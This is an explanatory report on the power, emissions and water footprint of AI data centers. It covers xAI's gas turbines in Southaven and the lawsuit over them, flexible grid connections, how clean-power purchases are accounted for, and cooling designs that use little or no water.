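xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, trains its Grok chatbot at Colossus 2, a data center in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis. The grid could not deliver enough power on the company's schedule, so xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It had done much the same at its first Memphis data center, where the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in 2025 before the county issued a permit for 15.

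Air permits for a gas plant often take 12 to 18 months. xAI did not wait for one in Southaven because Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that it would not need one. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP alleges in its complaint that xAI then installed turbines without permits from August to December, and that by April 2026 there were at least 27, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The NAACP told the court that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*, 2026).

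In March 2026 the state approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines, and the NAACP and two other groups appealed the decision. The temporary fleet kept growing, and by July regulators counted 69 temporary turbines, more than double the number xAI had acknowledged. The plant's capacity was then about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to that of the largest power plants in Mississippi.

Most of the evidence on pollution comes from calculations. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* puts the first 27 turbines' potential yearly emissions at more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog, along with up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) gives a figure of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides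 for the larger plant. These figures are for what the plants could release, and they come from a group that represents the NAACP in the case, so actual emissions are probably lower. How much lower is unclear because, according to Our Tupelo, no one officially tracks emissions from the temporary turbines under the state's exemption.

Opponents also cite an independent study that, according to the NAACP, estimated that the permanent turbines' particle pollution alone could cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year. State regulators maintain that nobody nearby will face unhealthy air. If the study is right, xAI could pay for the harm many times over, since 41 turbines supplying about 1,200 megawatts would support at least $12 billion a year in revenue on Cleanview's estimate. But the harm falls on people who get none of the revenue. The nearest homes are half a mile away, and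 about 94 percent of the Tennessee residents within five miles are Black, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*.

Neighbors complain about noise as much as exhaust. Gaffney describes a constant drone, like a plane that takes off and never leaves, and a $7 million sound wall that does little to muffle it. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, says the noise keeps her children up at night, and she does not believe her family could afford to move.

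The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue polluters. In June the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Pentagon called the data center critical to national security. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but could not end it. On October 30 she denied xAI's request to dismiss it. She found that the turbines do not count as mobile sources under the rules Mississippi adopted, and that the regulator's contrary advice did not bind the court.

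Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. If she finds that it did, the penalty could reach $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the first 27 turbines counted as one violation a day, the penalties would total about $1.2 billion a year. A 495-megawatt data center would bring in around $5 billion a year, so a company in a hurry might accept the penalties. An order to stop running the turbines or install pollution controls, which the NAACP also wants, would matter more to the neighbors. Catalysts can remove around 90 percent of a turbine's nitrogen oxides, but they don't reduce carbon dioxide.

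xAI is already retreating from the temporary turbines. In July it agreed with the state to remove all 69, as reported by Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, and it had shut off 11 by the end of August, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026). The permit for 41 permanent turbines means that gas will stay in Southaven, however, and in late October Elon Musk said that two more data centers there would open by the end of the year.

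### Flexible connections

A data center can also get a flexible connection to the existing grid, agreeing to draw less when the grid is short of power. In return, it may be connected sooner. Utilities build for the few busiest hours of the year, so many power plants and lines have spare capacity at most other times. Average demand on large US grids is only about 53 percent of the peak.

A data center can cut its draw from the grid by shifting work. A company can pause the training of a model and resume it later, or send a job to a data center in another region, but chatbot users need prompt answers. Alternatively, the data center can keep its computers running on batteries or on-site generators. Google has already reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in places including Oregon, Nebraska and Taiwan, according to *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025).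 This Duke University study made flexible connections a prominent idea in US energy policy.

Norris and colleagues asked how much new demand existing grids could take if the new customers were flexible. They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions, which together serve 95 percent of the country's peak demand. They treated each region's highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most it could serve. They then added a constant amount of new demand to every hour, and whenever the total exceeded the limit, the new customers had to cut the excess. The share of their energy that the new customers lose in a year is:

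sum over all hours of max(0, D + L − P) ÷ (8,760 × L)

Here D is existing demand in a given hour, L is the new demand, P is the limit for that season, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. For each region, the researchers looked for the value of L at which this share, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen level. The national totals were large:

| Share of energy cut | New demand served | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut |
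|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A cut of 0.25 percent equals losing all power for about 22 hours a year. The cuts are spread over 85 hours because most are partial, and in 88 percent of those hours the new customers keep at least half their power. The study cites one forecast that US data centers will add as much as 65 gigawatts of demand by 2029, so in theory the existing power plants could serve all of it.

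The estimate leaves out transmission, and a grid with enough power plants may still lack the lines to reach a particular site. It also ignores how fast plants can start up and change their output. The limits for spring and autumn are probably too generous, because Norris and colleagues applied the summer and winter peaks to months when many plants close for maintenance. They also left out the reserves that grids keep above their highest past demand, which lowers the estimate. The researchers say the results are not an accurate estimate of what can be added. Their 76 gigawatts is best read as evidence that the potential is large, and that potential will shrink if old plants close or other demand grows.

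Later modeling at Duke's Nicholas Institute found that flexible data centers could save the power system tens of billions of dollars over a decade and lower household prices, though the institute calls the specific findings illustrative. Household savings depend on the rules. If a capacity auction still counts a flexible data center's full demand, the price rises as much as it would for an inflexible one.

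Real tests have been much smaller. In 2025 Emerald AI, a startup, ran a trial on 256 AI chips in Phoenix with Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia and the local utility. Emerald's software cut the chips' power use by 25 percent for three hours while keeping performance within agreed limits. Three hours is longer than the average cut in the Duke study, and a 25 percent reduction would be enough in about 60 percent of the affected hours. In the remaining hours, a data center would need to cut computing further or use batteries or generators.

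Utilities have started to sign contracts that require data centers to use less power when the grid is strained. In August 2025 Google signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce AI work when electricity demand is high. A Texas law passed that year requires large new data centers to be able to cut their draw in a grid emergency, and PJM has been developing rules under which data centers that bring no new supply may face cuts before other customers. These arrangements make it more credible that data centers will cut back, but a utility can skip building a power plant only if it is confident they will do so on the day of the year when the grid is most strained.

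### Turbines, reactors and batteries in 2026

A developer that can afford any of these options may still be unable to get the equipment. GE Vernova, one of the three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and planned to produce about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026. At that rate, a new customer would wait around four years.

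The shortage pushes developers toward smaller machines they can get sooner, such as Oracle's engines and xAI's trailers. These tend to burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than a large modern plant, and some are dirtier. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reports that permits for the converted engines in Mississippi allow a 25 percent higher limit for pollutants. Data centers that stay on the grid face shortages too. Norris and colleagues cite waits of two to five years for transformers, which even a flexible data center needs.

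Nuclear power would satisfy more of the objectors, since plants emit no smog or carbon dioxide when they run, but very little new nuclear capacity will come online this decade. In 2025 companies were working to restart three closed US plants: Duane Arnold, Palisades in Michigan and a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Together they would supply about 2.2 gigawatts, slightly less than Oracle's gas engines in Texas. NextEra, which owns Duane Arnold, was aiming to restart it in 2029. New reactors take longer to build, and the two most recently completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Meta's nuclear deals, among the largest any company has made, cover 6.6 gigawatts by 2035.

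Batteries are quicker to install, and a typical large one can run at full power for about four hours. That is more than enough for the average cut in the Duke study, but not for a winter storm that strains the grid for several days and leaves little time to recharge.

Most data centers have diesel generators for those days. A developer in Rankin County, Mississippi, has applied to install 50 of them, totaling 150 megawatts. Harress reports that the permit would allow unlimited use in an emergency but does not clearly define "emergency." Running all 50 for 24 hours would burn about 250,000 gallons of diesel. If the site used them for every cut at the Duke study's lowest level, it would burn almost that much each year, often on hot afternoons when smog is at its worst.

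## Clean-power purchases and what they do to emissions

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all report that clean or renewable power matched 100 percent of the electricity they used in their latest reporting year. Their total emissions rose by between 16 and 45 percent that year. Part of the increase came from making chips, steel and concrete, which these purchases do not affect. The rest depends on how "matched" is defined, because a company can match all its electricity on paper while its data centers run on gas for much of the night.

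### How a power purchase agreement works

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy the output of a particular power plant. Solar farm developers usually have to borrow most of the construction cost, and lenders want a customer who has promised to buy the power for the next 10 to 20 years. A large technology company is ideal because lenders trust it to pay. Such agreements make up 90 percent of Google's clean energy portfolio of nearly 35 gigawatts, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), and have helped finance dozens of projects.

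In many of these deals, no electricity passes from the seller to the buyer. The solar farm sells its power on its local market, and the two companies settle the difference between the market price and the price they agreed on. If they agreed on $40 per megawatt-hour, the technology company pays the solar farm $10 when the market price is $30, and the solar farm pays the technology company $15 when it is $55. The farm earns $40 either way, and the data center draws its power from its own local grid, which may be a thousand miles away.

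The buyer also gets renewable energy certificates. A US wind or solar farm earns one for each megawatt-hour it produces, and only the company that uses up the certificate may claim that megawatt-hour as its own. Plant owners can sell certificates separately from the power, and these "unbundled" certificates do the least for the climate. If wind farms need $40 per megawatt-hour to cover their costs and certificates bring in $2, very few farms will get built because of the certificates.

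### Additionality, location and timing

A claim to run on clean power can fail in three ways:

- Additionality is about whether the plant exists because of the buyer. A contract that persuades a bank to finance a new wind farm is additional, and a certificate from a wind farm that opened 15 years ago is not.
- Location is about whether the plant can supply the grid that the data center uses. Current accounting rules treat the United States as one market, so a company can match a data center in Virginia with a solar farm in Texas, whose grid has few connections to the rest of the country.
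- Timing is about whether the plant produces power when the data center uses it. Solar farms produce nothing at night, when a data center may use almost as much power as it does at noon.

Most companies use annual matching. They buy clean power equal to their total electricity use for the year, regardless of the hours in which the power is produced and used. Hourly matching means buying clean power produced in the same hour, and on the same grid, as the electricity used. It does not ensure that the purchase adds new clean power, since a company could match every hour with a reactor that has been running for 40 years. *Untangling Carbon-free Energy Attribution and Carbon Intensity Estimation for Carbon-aware Computing* (2023) also cautions that a company that matches every hour still relies on a grid that needs fossil fuel plants.

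### A data center that runs on solar power on paper

Suppose a data center draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its owner agrees to buy power from a new solar farm on the same grid. The farm produces 300 megawatts for eight hours a day, which is also 2,400 megawatt-hours. Under annual matching, the owner can report zero emissions from electricity.

The data center uses only a third of the solar power as the farm produces it. Assume that an extra megawatt-hour of demand adds 0.3 tonnes (metric tons) of carbon dioxide during solar hours and 0.4 tonnes at other times, and that an extra megawatt-hour of clean power avoids the same amount.

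| | Eight solar hours | Other 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Data center's use | 800 MWh | 1,600 MWh |
| Solar output | 2,400 MWh | 0 |
| Effect on the rest of the grid | 1,600 MWh surplus | 1,600 MWh shortfall |
| Change in emissions | −480 tonnes | +640 tonnes |

On balance, the data center adds 160 tonnes a day, or about 58,000 tonnes a year. Without the solar farm, it would add 880 tonnes a day (800 × 0.3 + 1,600 × 0.4), or about 321,000 tonnes a year.

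If the solar farm would have been built anyway, however, it would have saved the same emissions without the data center, so the data center is responsible for the full 880 tonnes a day. Additionality matters much more than timing in this example, because a lack of additionality adds 720 tonnes a day to the data center's emissions, while the mismatch in timing adds 160.

Location can matter just as much, and a distant solar farm sometimes cuts emissions more than a nearby one. If the company paid for the same solar farm on a coal-heavy grid, where each megawatt-hour avoids 0.8 tonnes of emissions, the farm would avoid 1,920 tonnes a day. Subtracting the data center's 880 tonnes leaves a net cut of 1,040 tonnes a day. Matching the data center's use every hour with clean power on its own grid would only bring its emissions down to zero.

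### What models find about hourly matching

Energy modelers try to work out which purchases are additional. They use software to find the cheapest set of power plants that can meet a region's demand in every hour. They then add a group of companies that buy clean power under one rule or another, and compare the region's total emissions.

Princeton University's ZERO Lab, an energy modeling group, published one of the main studies of this kind in the journal *Joule* in 2024. In its models of US grids, annual matching had almost no long-run effect on emissions because companies bought the cheapest wind and solar power, most of which developers would have built anyway. In the example, emissions would be much closer to 880 tonnes a day than to 160. Hourly matching reduced emissions because companies had to pay for storage and for plants that run at night, which the market would not yet have built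 otherwise.

*On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* (Riepin and Brown, 2024) also found that hourly matching cuts emissions for both the buyer and the wider power system and leads to earlier use of advanced energy technologies. The benefit held in different places and persisted as grids became cleaner. Google, which has its own hourly matching goal, funded Riepin's research.

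Hourly matching costs more than annual matching, and how much more depends heavily on how strict the target is. In an earlier report on European grids, Riepin and Brown found that companies could match 90 to 95 percent of their electricity use hour by hour for only slightly more than the cost of annual matching, by adding batteries to wind and solar power. Above 95 percent, the cost rose steeply unless companies could also use options such as advanced geothermal plants or storage that can supply power for much longer than ordinary batteries.

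The cost rises so steeply because of bad weather. In the example, a battery that held the 1,600 megawatt-hour surplus could power the data center through an ordinary night, ignoring losses. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $320 million, or three to four months of the site's revenue on Cleanview's estimate. If clouds cut the solar farm's output to a quarter of its usual level for a week, the shortfall would be 1,800 megawatt-hours a day. Covering that from storage would take 12,600 megawatt-hours of batteries, which would cost about $2.5 billion and sit mostly idle for the rest of the year.

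The Princeton result probably somewhat understates how much annual matching cuts emissions in the United States in 2026. In this kind of model, developers build every solar farm that would cover its costs in the market, whereas real lenders often insist on a contract first. S&P Global (2026), in research on Microsoft's energy purchases, adds that the federal government is withdrawing its support, so fewer projects can probably go ahead without a committed buyer. But where grid connections are the bottleneck, a contract may do little more than determine who gets the power from projects already near the front of the queue.

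### What the largest buyers report

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the most widely used rules for corporate emissions accounting, requires companies to report their electricity emissions in two ways. As defined in its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where a company operates. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company chose to buy, so power covered by a solar contract counts as zero.

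The two methods give very different results. The figures below for Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, Microsoft's from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), and Meta's from its *2025 Independent Accountants Review Report* (2025). All figures are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and Microsoft's years end in June.

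| Company and year | Location-based | Market-based | Reduction from contracts and certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 81% |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 9.96 | 0.26 | 97% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 77% |
| Meta, 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 | 99.98% |

A critic quoted by Computer Weekly in 2025 accused Google of using clean power bought elsewhere "to obscure real emissions". He was right that the market-based figure is too flattering, because a company gets full credit even for a wind farm that would have existed without its contract. But the location-based figure doesn't show real emissions either, because the company gets no credit for a wind farm that exists only because it signed a contract.

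Microsoft's figures for the two years show how much certificates can change reported emissions. Its market-based emissions rose 945 percent, while its location-based emissions rose only 21 percent and its electricity use rose 24 percent. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) attributes much of the jump to Microsoft's decision to stop relying on certificates from existing projects, which don't necessarily lead to new ones. Microsoft deserves credit for a change that made its reported emissions look worse. But the change also suggests that the 97 percent reduction it reported a year earlier rested partly on certificates that had led to very few new projects.

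Microsoft's renewable-power contracts and on-site generation covered 34.5 of the 37 terawatt-hours of electricity it used. It still reports that 100 percent of its electricity is renewable, because that measure also includes the renewable share of the ordinary grid supply.

Alphabet reaches 100 percent by pooling its operations around the world. Contracts and certificates cut its reported electricity emissions by 93 percent in North America but by only 16 percent in Asia and the Pacific. S&P Global notes that Google's data centers there are in places with little land for wind and solar farms.

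Google also measures, hour by hour, how much of its data centers' electricity comes from carbon-free sources. The share was 65 percent in 2025, down from 66 percent in 2024. This measure includes carbon-free power that was already on the local grid, so fossil fuels supplied the other 35 percent, or nearly 15 of the 42 terawatt-hours the data centers used. If efficient gas plants produced all of that, they emitted about 5.4 million tonnes, almost twice what Alphabet reports under the market-based method. Coal plants produced some of it, so actual emissions were probably higher.

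Keeping the hourly share almost level was still an achievement, since the data centers' electricity use grew 38 percent that year. Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts of clean energy in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) includes energy storage agreements in that total, although storage generates no electricity.

Amazon reports that renewable energy matched all of its electricity use in 2025 for the third year in a row. Its emissions from purchased electricity still rose 34 percent, to about 4 million tonnes, or 5 percent of its total footprint of 80.85 million tonnes, which includes its delivery business. Amazon has backed projects with a combined capacity of 42 gigawatts and puts their yearly output at 131 terawatt-hours. That averages about 15 gigawatts, because wind and solar farms run well below full power most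 of the time. Once all the projects are open, they could therefore match the yearly consumption of about 15 gigawatts of data centers running at full power.

Meta's total emissions rose 45 percent in 2025, to 11.9 million tonnes after counting its clean-energy contracts and 21.7 million before. Clancy (2026) reports in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* that Meta is reconsidering its goal of net-zero emissions by 2030 and is the first of the four companies to say so publicly. Meta has contracted for more than 30 gigawatts of clean energy, but less than half of that capacity is running.

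Even if every clean-power contract added a new plant, the purchases would not eliminate a company's emissions. Solar power bought for a data center, for example, does not supply the factories that make its chips. Alphabet's emissions from its supply chain and other indirect sources came to 15.9 million tonnes in 2025, slightly more than its location-based electricity emissions. At Microsoft, emissions from capital goods, which include buildings and servers, rose 44 percent in a year to 9 million tonnes.

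### Gas plants alongside clean contracts

The four companies' clean-power contracts are growing at the same time as the gas plants that serve their data centers. The IEA estimates that gas supplied a little over 40 percent of US data centers' electricity in 2024 and projects that it will supply about 60 percent by 2030. If data centers double or triple their electricity use over that period, as the federal forecast of their share of US electricity suggests, gas would have to supply 70 to 80 percent of the increase.

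Meta has some of the largest gas projects. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) lists more than 5,200 megawatts that Entergy plans in Louisiana, 200 megawatts in Ohio and 521 megawatts in Utah. If all these plants matched the efficiency of a large modern gas plant and ran at 70 percent of capacity, they would emit about 13 million tonnes a year, more than Meta's entire reported footprint for 2025. Meta could still report almost no emissions for the power it takes from Entergy's grid if it bought enough solar certificates elsewhere in the country.

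Companies say they use gas because clean power takes too long to connect. Blair Swedeen, who leads Meta's net-zero work, told Changemakr that connection queues can last four to seven years. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports that Google's chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt, has not ruled out gas for new data centers in the short term, citing "market realities" and its role in keeping the grid reliable. The delays are real, and they mean that many data centers will open on gas and get their clean power years later, if the clean-power projects go ahead. Meta is also looking to pay for cleaner gas production elsewhere to offset some of the methane that leaks from its gas supply, but this would not reduce the carbon dioxide from burning the gas.

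### The dispute over the accounting rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol allows companies to claim 100 percent clean power through annual matching. Linklaters' *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting* explains that disclosure laws in the European Union, Britain and California build on the Protocol's rules, so a change to those rules would affect much more than voluntary pledges.

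In October 2025 the organization proposed that large companies match their clean-power claims to their electricity use hour by hour, counting only power that could plausibly reach the places where they use it. Smaller organizations could keep matching annually, and companies without hourly data could use standard estimates. A "legacy clause" would protect existing contracts.

Most commenters disliked hourly matching. Only 22 percent strongly favored it, and only 12 percent of businesses did, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. Opponents said the requirement would discourage companies from buying clean energy, would be hard to administer and audit, and should be optional. The low support partly reflects who replied, since companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62 percent of respondents and many of them would bear the cost. But nonprofits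 and academics, who mostly would not bear it, were evenly split.

Google's purchasing already fits the hourly proposal. In 2025 it began using certificates that record the hour when a plant produced its power, and *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes the company's plans to expand their use. Other large businesses have joined a coalition for round-the-clock carbon-free electricity, which the nonprofit Climate Group launched in June 2026 (BusinessGreen, *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition*, 2026).

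Amazon co-founded a rival group, the Emissions First Partnership, which wants the rules to reward investments according to the emissions they avoid. WattTime, a nonprofit that measures power plant emissions, also argues that some options cost less than hourly matching and do more for the climate. One is the solar farm on the coal-heavy grid in the example above, which cuts emissions more than perfect hourly matching does. But under a strict hourly rule, the company could not count it against its own electricity use.

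This argument is strong if the distant solar farm is additional. The Princeton study gives a reason to doubt that it is, because developers may build cheap solar power on a coal-heavy grid without any help. Hourly matching is harder to satisfy with projects that would have been built anyway, since few developers are building geothermal plants or week-long storage without a committed buyer. Some respondents wanted to test for additionality directly by letting companies count only newer clean energy projects.

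In July 2026 the organization's board asked its experts to develop several market-based methods that reflect these different views. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that a second consultation would follow later in the year and that the final standard was due in 2027. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate goals, has left hourly matching optional for now. Wright's *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (2026) reported that the initiative would still require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour.

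Requiring disclosure but not matching is a sensible compromise. Climate groups could see how much fossil power a data center uses, and a company that pays for solar farms on a dirtier grid could report that separately. Amazon says it will publish the percentage of its operations' energy that is carbon-free, but it gives no date.

### New clean power, or someone else's?

The best argument for clean-power purchases is that they can fund technologies few other customers would support. In 2021 Google agreed to finance a pilot plant in Nevada for Fervo Energy, which drills for geothermal heat where conventional plants cannot operate. The pilot opened in 2023. Nevada regulators then approved a deal for the local utility to buy 115 megawatts from a larger Fervo plant and resell it to Google. Fervo is now developing a 500-megawatt project in Utah. If the technology becomes cheap, its climate benefit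 could far exceed the emissions of the data centers whose owners first paid for it.

Google has also signed up for 500 megawatts of small nuclear reactors in Tennessee, 150 megawatts of conventional geothermal power in Nevada, 200 megawatts from a planned fusion plant in Virginia and 615 megawatts from the restarted Duane Arnold reactor. Together with the 115 megawatts from Fervo, these deals come to nearly 1,600 megawatts of power that doesn't depend on the weather. They would supply only about as much electricity as Google's data centers added to their consumption in 2025. Most of the power is due between 2028 and 2035, and nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant. Amazon has a larger but later goal of 5 gigawatts of new reactors by 2039.

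Other deals buy power from clean plants that already exist. Google has a 20-year agreement for 670 megawatts from two Pennsylvania hydroelectric plants that opened in 1910 and 1931. Amazon's contract for power from the Susquehanna nuclear plant covers 1,900 megawatts, or about 15 terawatt-hours a year, through 2042. If the reactors would have kept running without the contract and gas plants replace that power for other customers, the gas plants would emit around 5.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than Amazon reports for all the electricity it buys.

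Amazon responds that long-term contracts give nuclear plants stable prices and help prevent shutdowns. This was a good argument in the 2010s, when cheap gas forced several US reactors to close. It is weaker in PJM's region today, where supply is short and an existing reactor can sell its power easily. A contract that pays to increase a reactor's output or extend its license would have a better claim to be additional.

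Even contracts for new wind and solar farms can take clean power away from other buyers. John Powers, a former executive at the energy company Schneider Electric, told Trellis that fewer businesses have signed power purchase agreements in 2026, partly because demand from data center companies is pushing up prices and businesses are waiting for the new accounting rules. Higher prices should eventually encourage developers to build more, but until then a data center's new solar contract may leave another buyer, such as a supermarket chain, without one.

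US utilities are also responding to data centers by expanding fossil fuel infrastructure and delaying the closure of coal plants, as investors who want Meta to explain how it will meet its climate goals point out in PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. A coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If a 1,000-megawatt plant runs at half its capacity for five more years because of new demand, it emits about 22 million extra tonnes. Those emissions appear in the utility's accounts, and a data center company with enough certificates can leave them out of its market-based total.

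## Cooling with little or no water

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. AI chips would burn out within minutes if nothing carried that heat away, and in many places evaporating water is the most efficient way to remove it. Residents object to losing the water, so some developers now offer designs that evaporate little or none. Those designs work, but they need more electricity, especially on hot days, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

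### How the heat gets out

Heat leaves a data center in two stages, as Han, Li and colleagues explain in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026). First, air or liquid carries it from the chips to a heat exchanger. AI chips produce so much heat that developers often pipe liquid right up to them, in a closed loop from which nothing evaporates. Then the building has to release the heat outdoors, and its water use depends on how it does that:

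- Cooling towers evaporate water all year round.
- Outside-air cooling blows air from outdoors through the building. Many sites add water on hot days (above 85°F at Microsoft's), when the air passes over wet pads and evaporation cools it.
- Dry coolers work like a car radiator, with fans blowing air across pipes of warm liquid. In hot weather, chillers with compressors cool the liquid further, as in a home air conditioner. Neither evaporates any water.

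Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a cooling tower needs roughly 1.5 liters for every kilowatt-hour of heat it removes.

A developer who calls a data center "closed-loop" may be describing only the pipes around the chips. Han and colleagues give the example of a site under construction in Indiana, whose owner advertises a closed-loop system that recirculates the same water. The owner has also reserved 8 million gallons a day to cool the building by evaporation in extreme heat. Residents would learn more by asking how many gallons a site will draw on the hottest day of the year.

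### Water usage effectiveness

Engineers compare sites by their water usage effectiveness, which is the liters of water a data center evaporates in a year divided by the kilowatt-hours its computers use. A lower figure is better. Microsoft counts all the water it withdraws, including what goes down the drain, so its figures are somewhat high by comparison.

A data center whose computers draw about 48 megawatts on average needs 417 million kilowatt-hours a year to run them. At Microsoft's average of 0.30 liters of water per kilowatt-hour in the year to June 2024, the site would use 125 million liters (33 million gallons) a year, about as much as 270 homes. With cooling towers running all year at 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, it would use five times as much.

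Microsoft has since cut its average to 0.27, while Trellis puts the industry average at 0.84. Han and colleagues used five hyperscalers' 2024 reports to calculate company averages, which ranged from 0.10 to 1.36. Climate explains some of the variation. Microsoft reports 0.03 for Europe, the Middle East and Africa but 0.34 for the Americas, so residents can't infer much about their own town from a company's global figure.

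### Microsoft's water-free design

In August 2024 Microsoft introduced a data center design that uses no water for cooling once builders have filled the loop. Microsoft's *Sustainable by design* (2024) puts the saving at more than 125 million liters a year per data center. This matches the example above because the company calculated it from its fleet average. The saving would be several times larger compared with a site that has cooling towers, and zero compared with a site in Sweden, where outside air is cool enough all year.

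By late 2026 the design was running at two sites. One, near Atlanta, began operating in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Filling its loop took as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the liquid should last at least six years. The other, which covers 315 acres in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, was fully operational by June 2026, according to Lehr's *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (2026). Microsoft also planned a pilot in Phoenix for 2026, but it expects the sites it has designed this way since August 2024 to start opening only in late 2027.

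Even Mount Pleasant uses some water. The closed loop cools more than 90 percent of the site, and the rest is cooled with outside air, or with water on the hottest days, according to Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*.

Most of Microsoft's older sites will keep evaporating some water. *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* (Priest and Solomon) describes about 90 percent of the company's data centers as "low- to zero-water". This includes sites cooled with outside air, which can use up to 300 million liters a year. In Georgia, Microsoft switches such sites to evaporative cooling on roughly the 55 hottest days of the year. The other 10 percent are legacy data centers, and a site with cooling towers uses between 750 million and 1.15 billion liters a year. In Phoenix, better controls cut water use per kilowatt-hour by 23 percent in a year.

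Vantage Data Centers expects its closed-loop site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, to use at most about 22,000 gallons of water a day, as much as 65 homes, according to The Daily Reporter (2026). Many data centers in Northern Virginia also use dry cooling. But Han and colleagues found that several large technology companies have secured water for evaporative cooling at their newest AI campuses. In Louisiana, one company has committed up to $400 million to public water infrastructure so that it can use evaporative cooling, which it chose over a waterless option to save electricity.

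### More electricity, and water at the power plant

A dry-cooled data center can get rid of most of its heat with fans on a cool day, but it uses much more power on a hot day because its compressors have to push heat into hot air.

Han and colleagues compare two data centers that one company runs in Nevada. Over a year, the one that relies mainly on dry cooling used 6.4 to 10.2 percent more electricity per unit of computing than the one that relies heavily on evaporation. The difference is greater in summer. Technology companies have reported that water-cooled data centers can use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially when demand on the grid peaks. At those rates, a site that needs 100 megawatts on a hot afternoon with evaporative cooling would need 133 to 154 megawatts without it.

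Companies that want a town's water have a reason to choose a flattering comparison. Newer AI chips also tolerate warmer liquid, so fans can do more of the cooling. Microsoft expects its water-free design to cause only a "nominal" increase in yearly energy use, but gives no number. Its estimate and the much higher summer figures could both be right, since energy use can rise sharply on a few afternoons but only slightly over the year. But utilities have to build for those afternoons, and households in PJM's region share the cost through the capacity auction.

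Power plants evaporate water too. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that electricity generation accounted for 92.5 percent of the water US data centers used, and cooling for 7.5 percent (cited in Gigafact, 2026). Ceres, a sustainability nonprofit, also found that the power plants that supply data centers use far more water than direct cooling does (reported in Boudreau, *Data centers’ hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*, 2026).

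Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that data centers use 17 to 19 billion gallons of water a year directly, and that generating their electricity uses another 211 billion at power plants. The power plant total is about 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, more than coal, gas or nuclear plants typically evaporate. It probably includes a lot of evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, and most of that evaporation would happen even without data centers. An efficient gas plant with a cooling tower evaporates about 0.75 liters per kilowatt-hour, and wind and solar farms use almost no water.

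The table below applies both rates to the 48-megawatt example. With cooling towers, the site uses 16 percent more electricity than its computers alone, which is Microsoft's average in the Americas. With dry cooling, it uses 8 percent on top of that, about the middle of the Nevada range.

| Water evaporated, million gallons a year | Cooling towers | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| At the data center | 165 | 0 |
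| At power plants, if gas supplies all the electricity | 96 | 104 |
| At power plants, at the national average | 575 | 621 |

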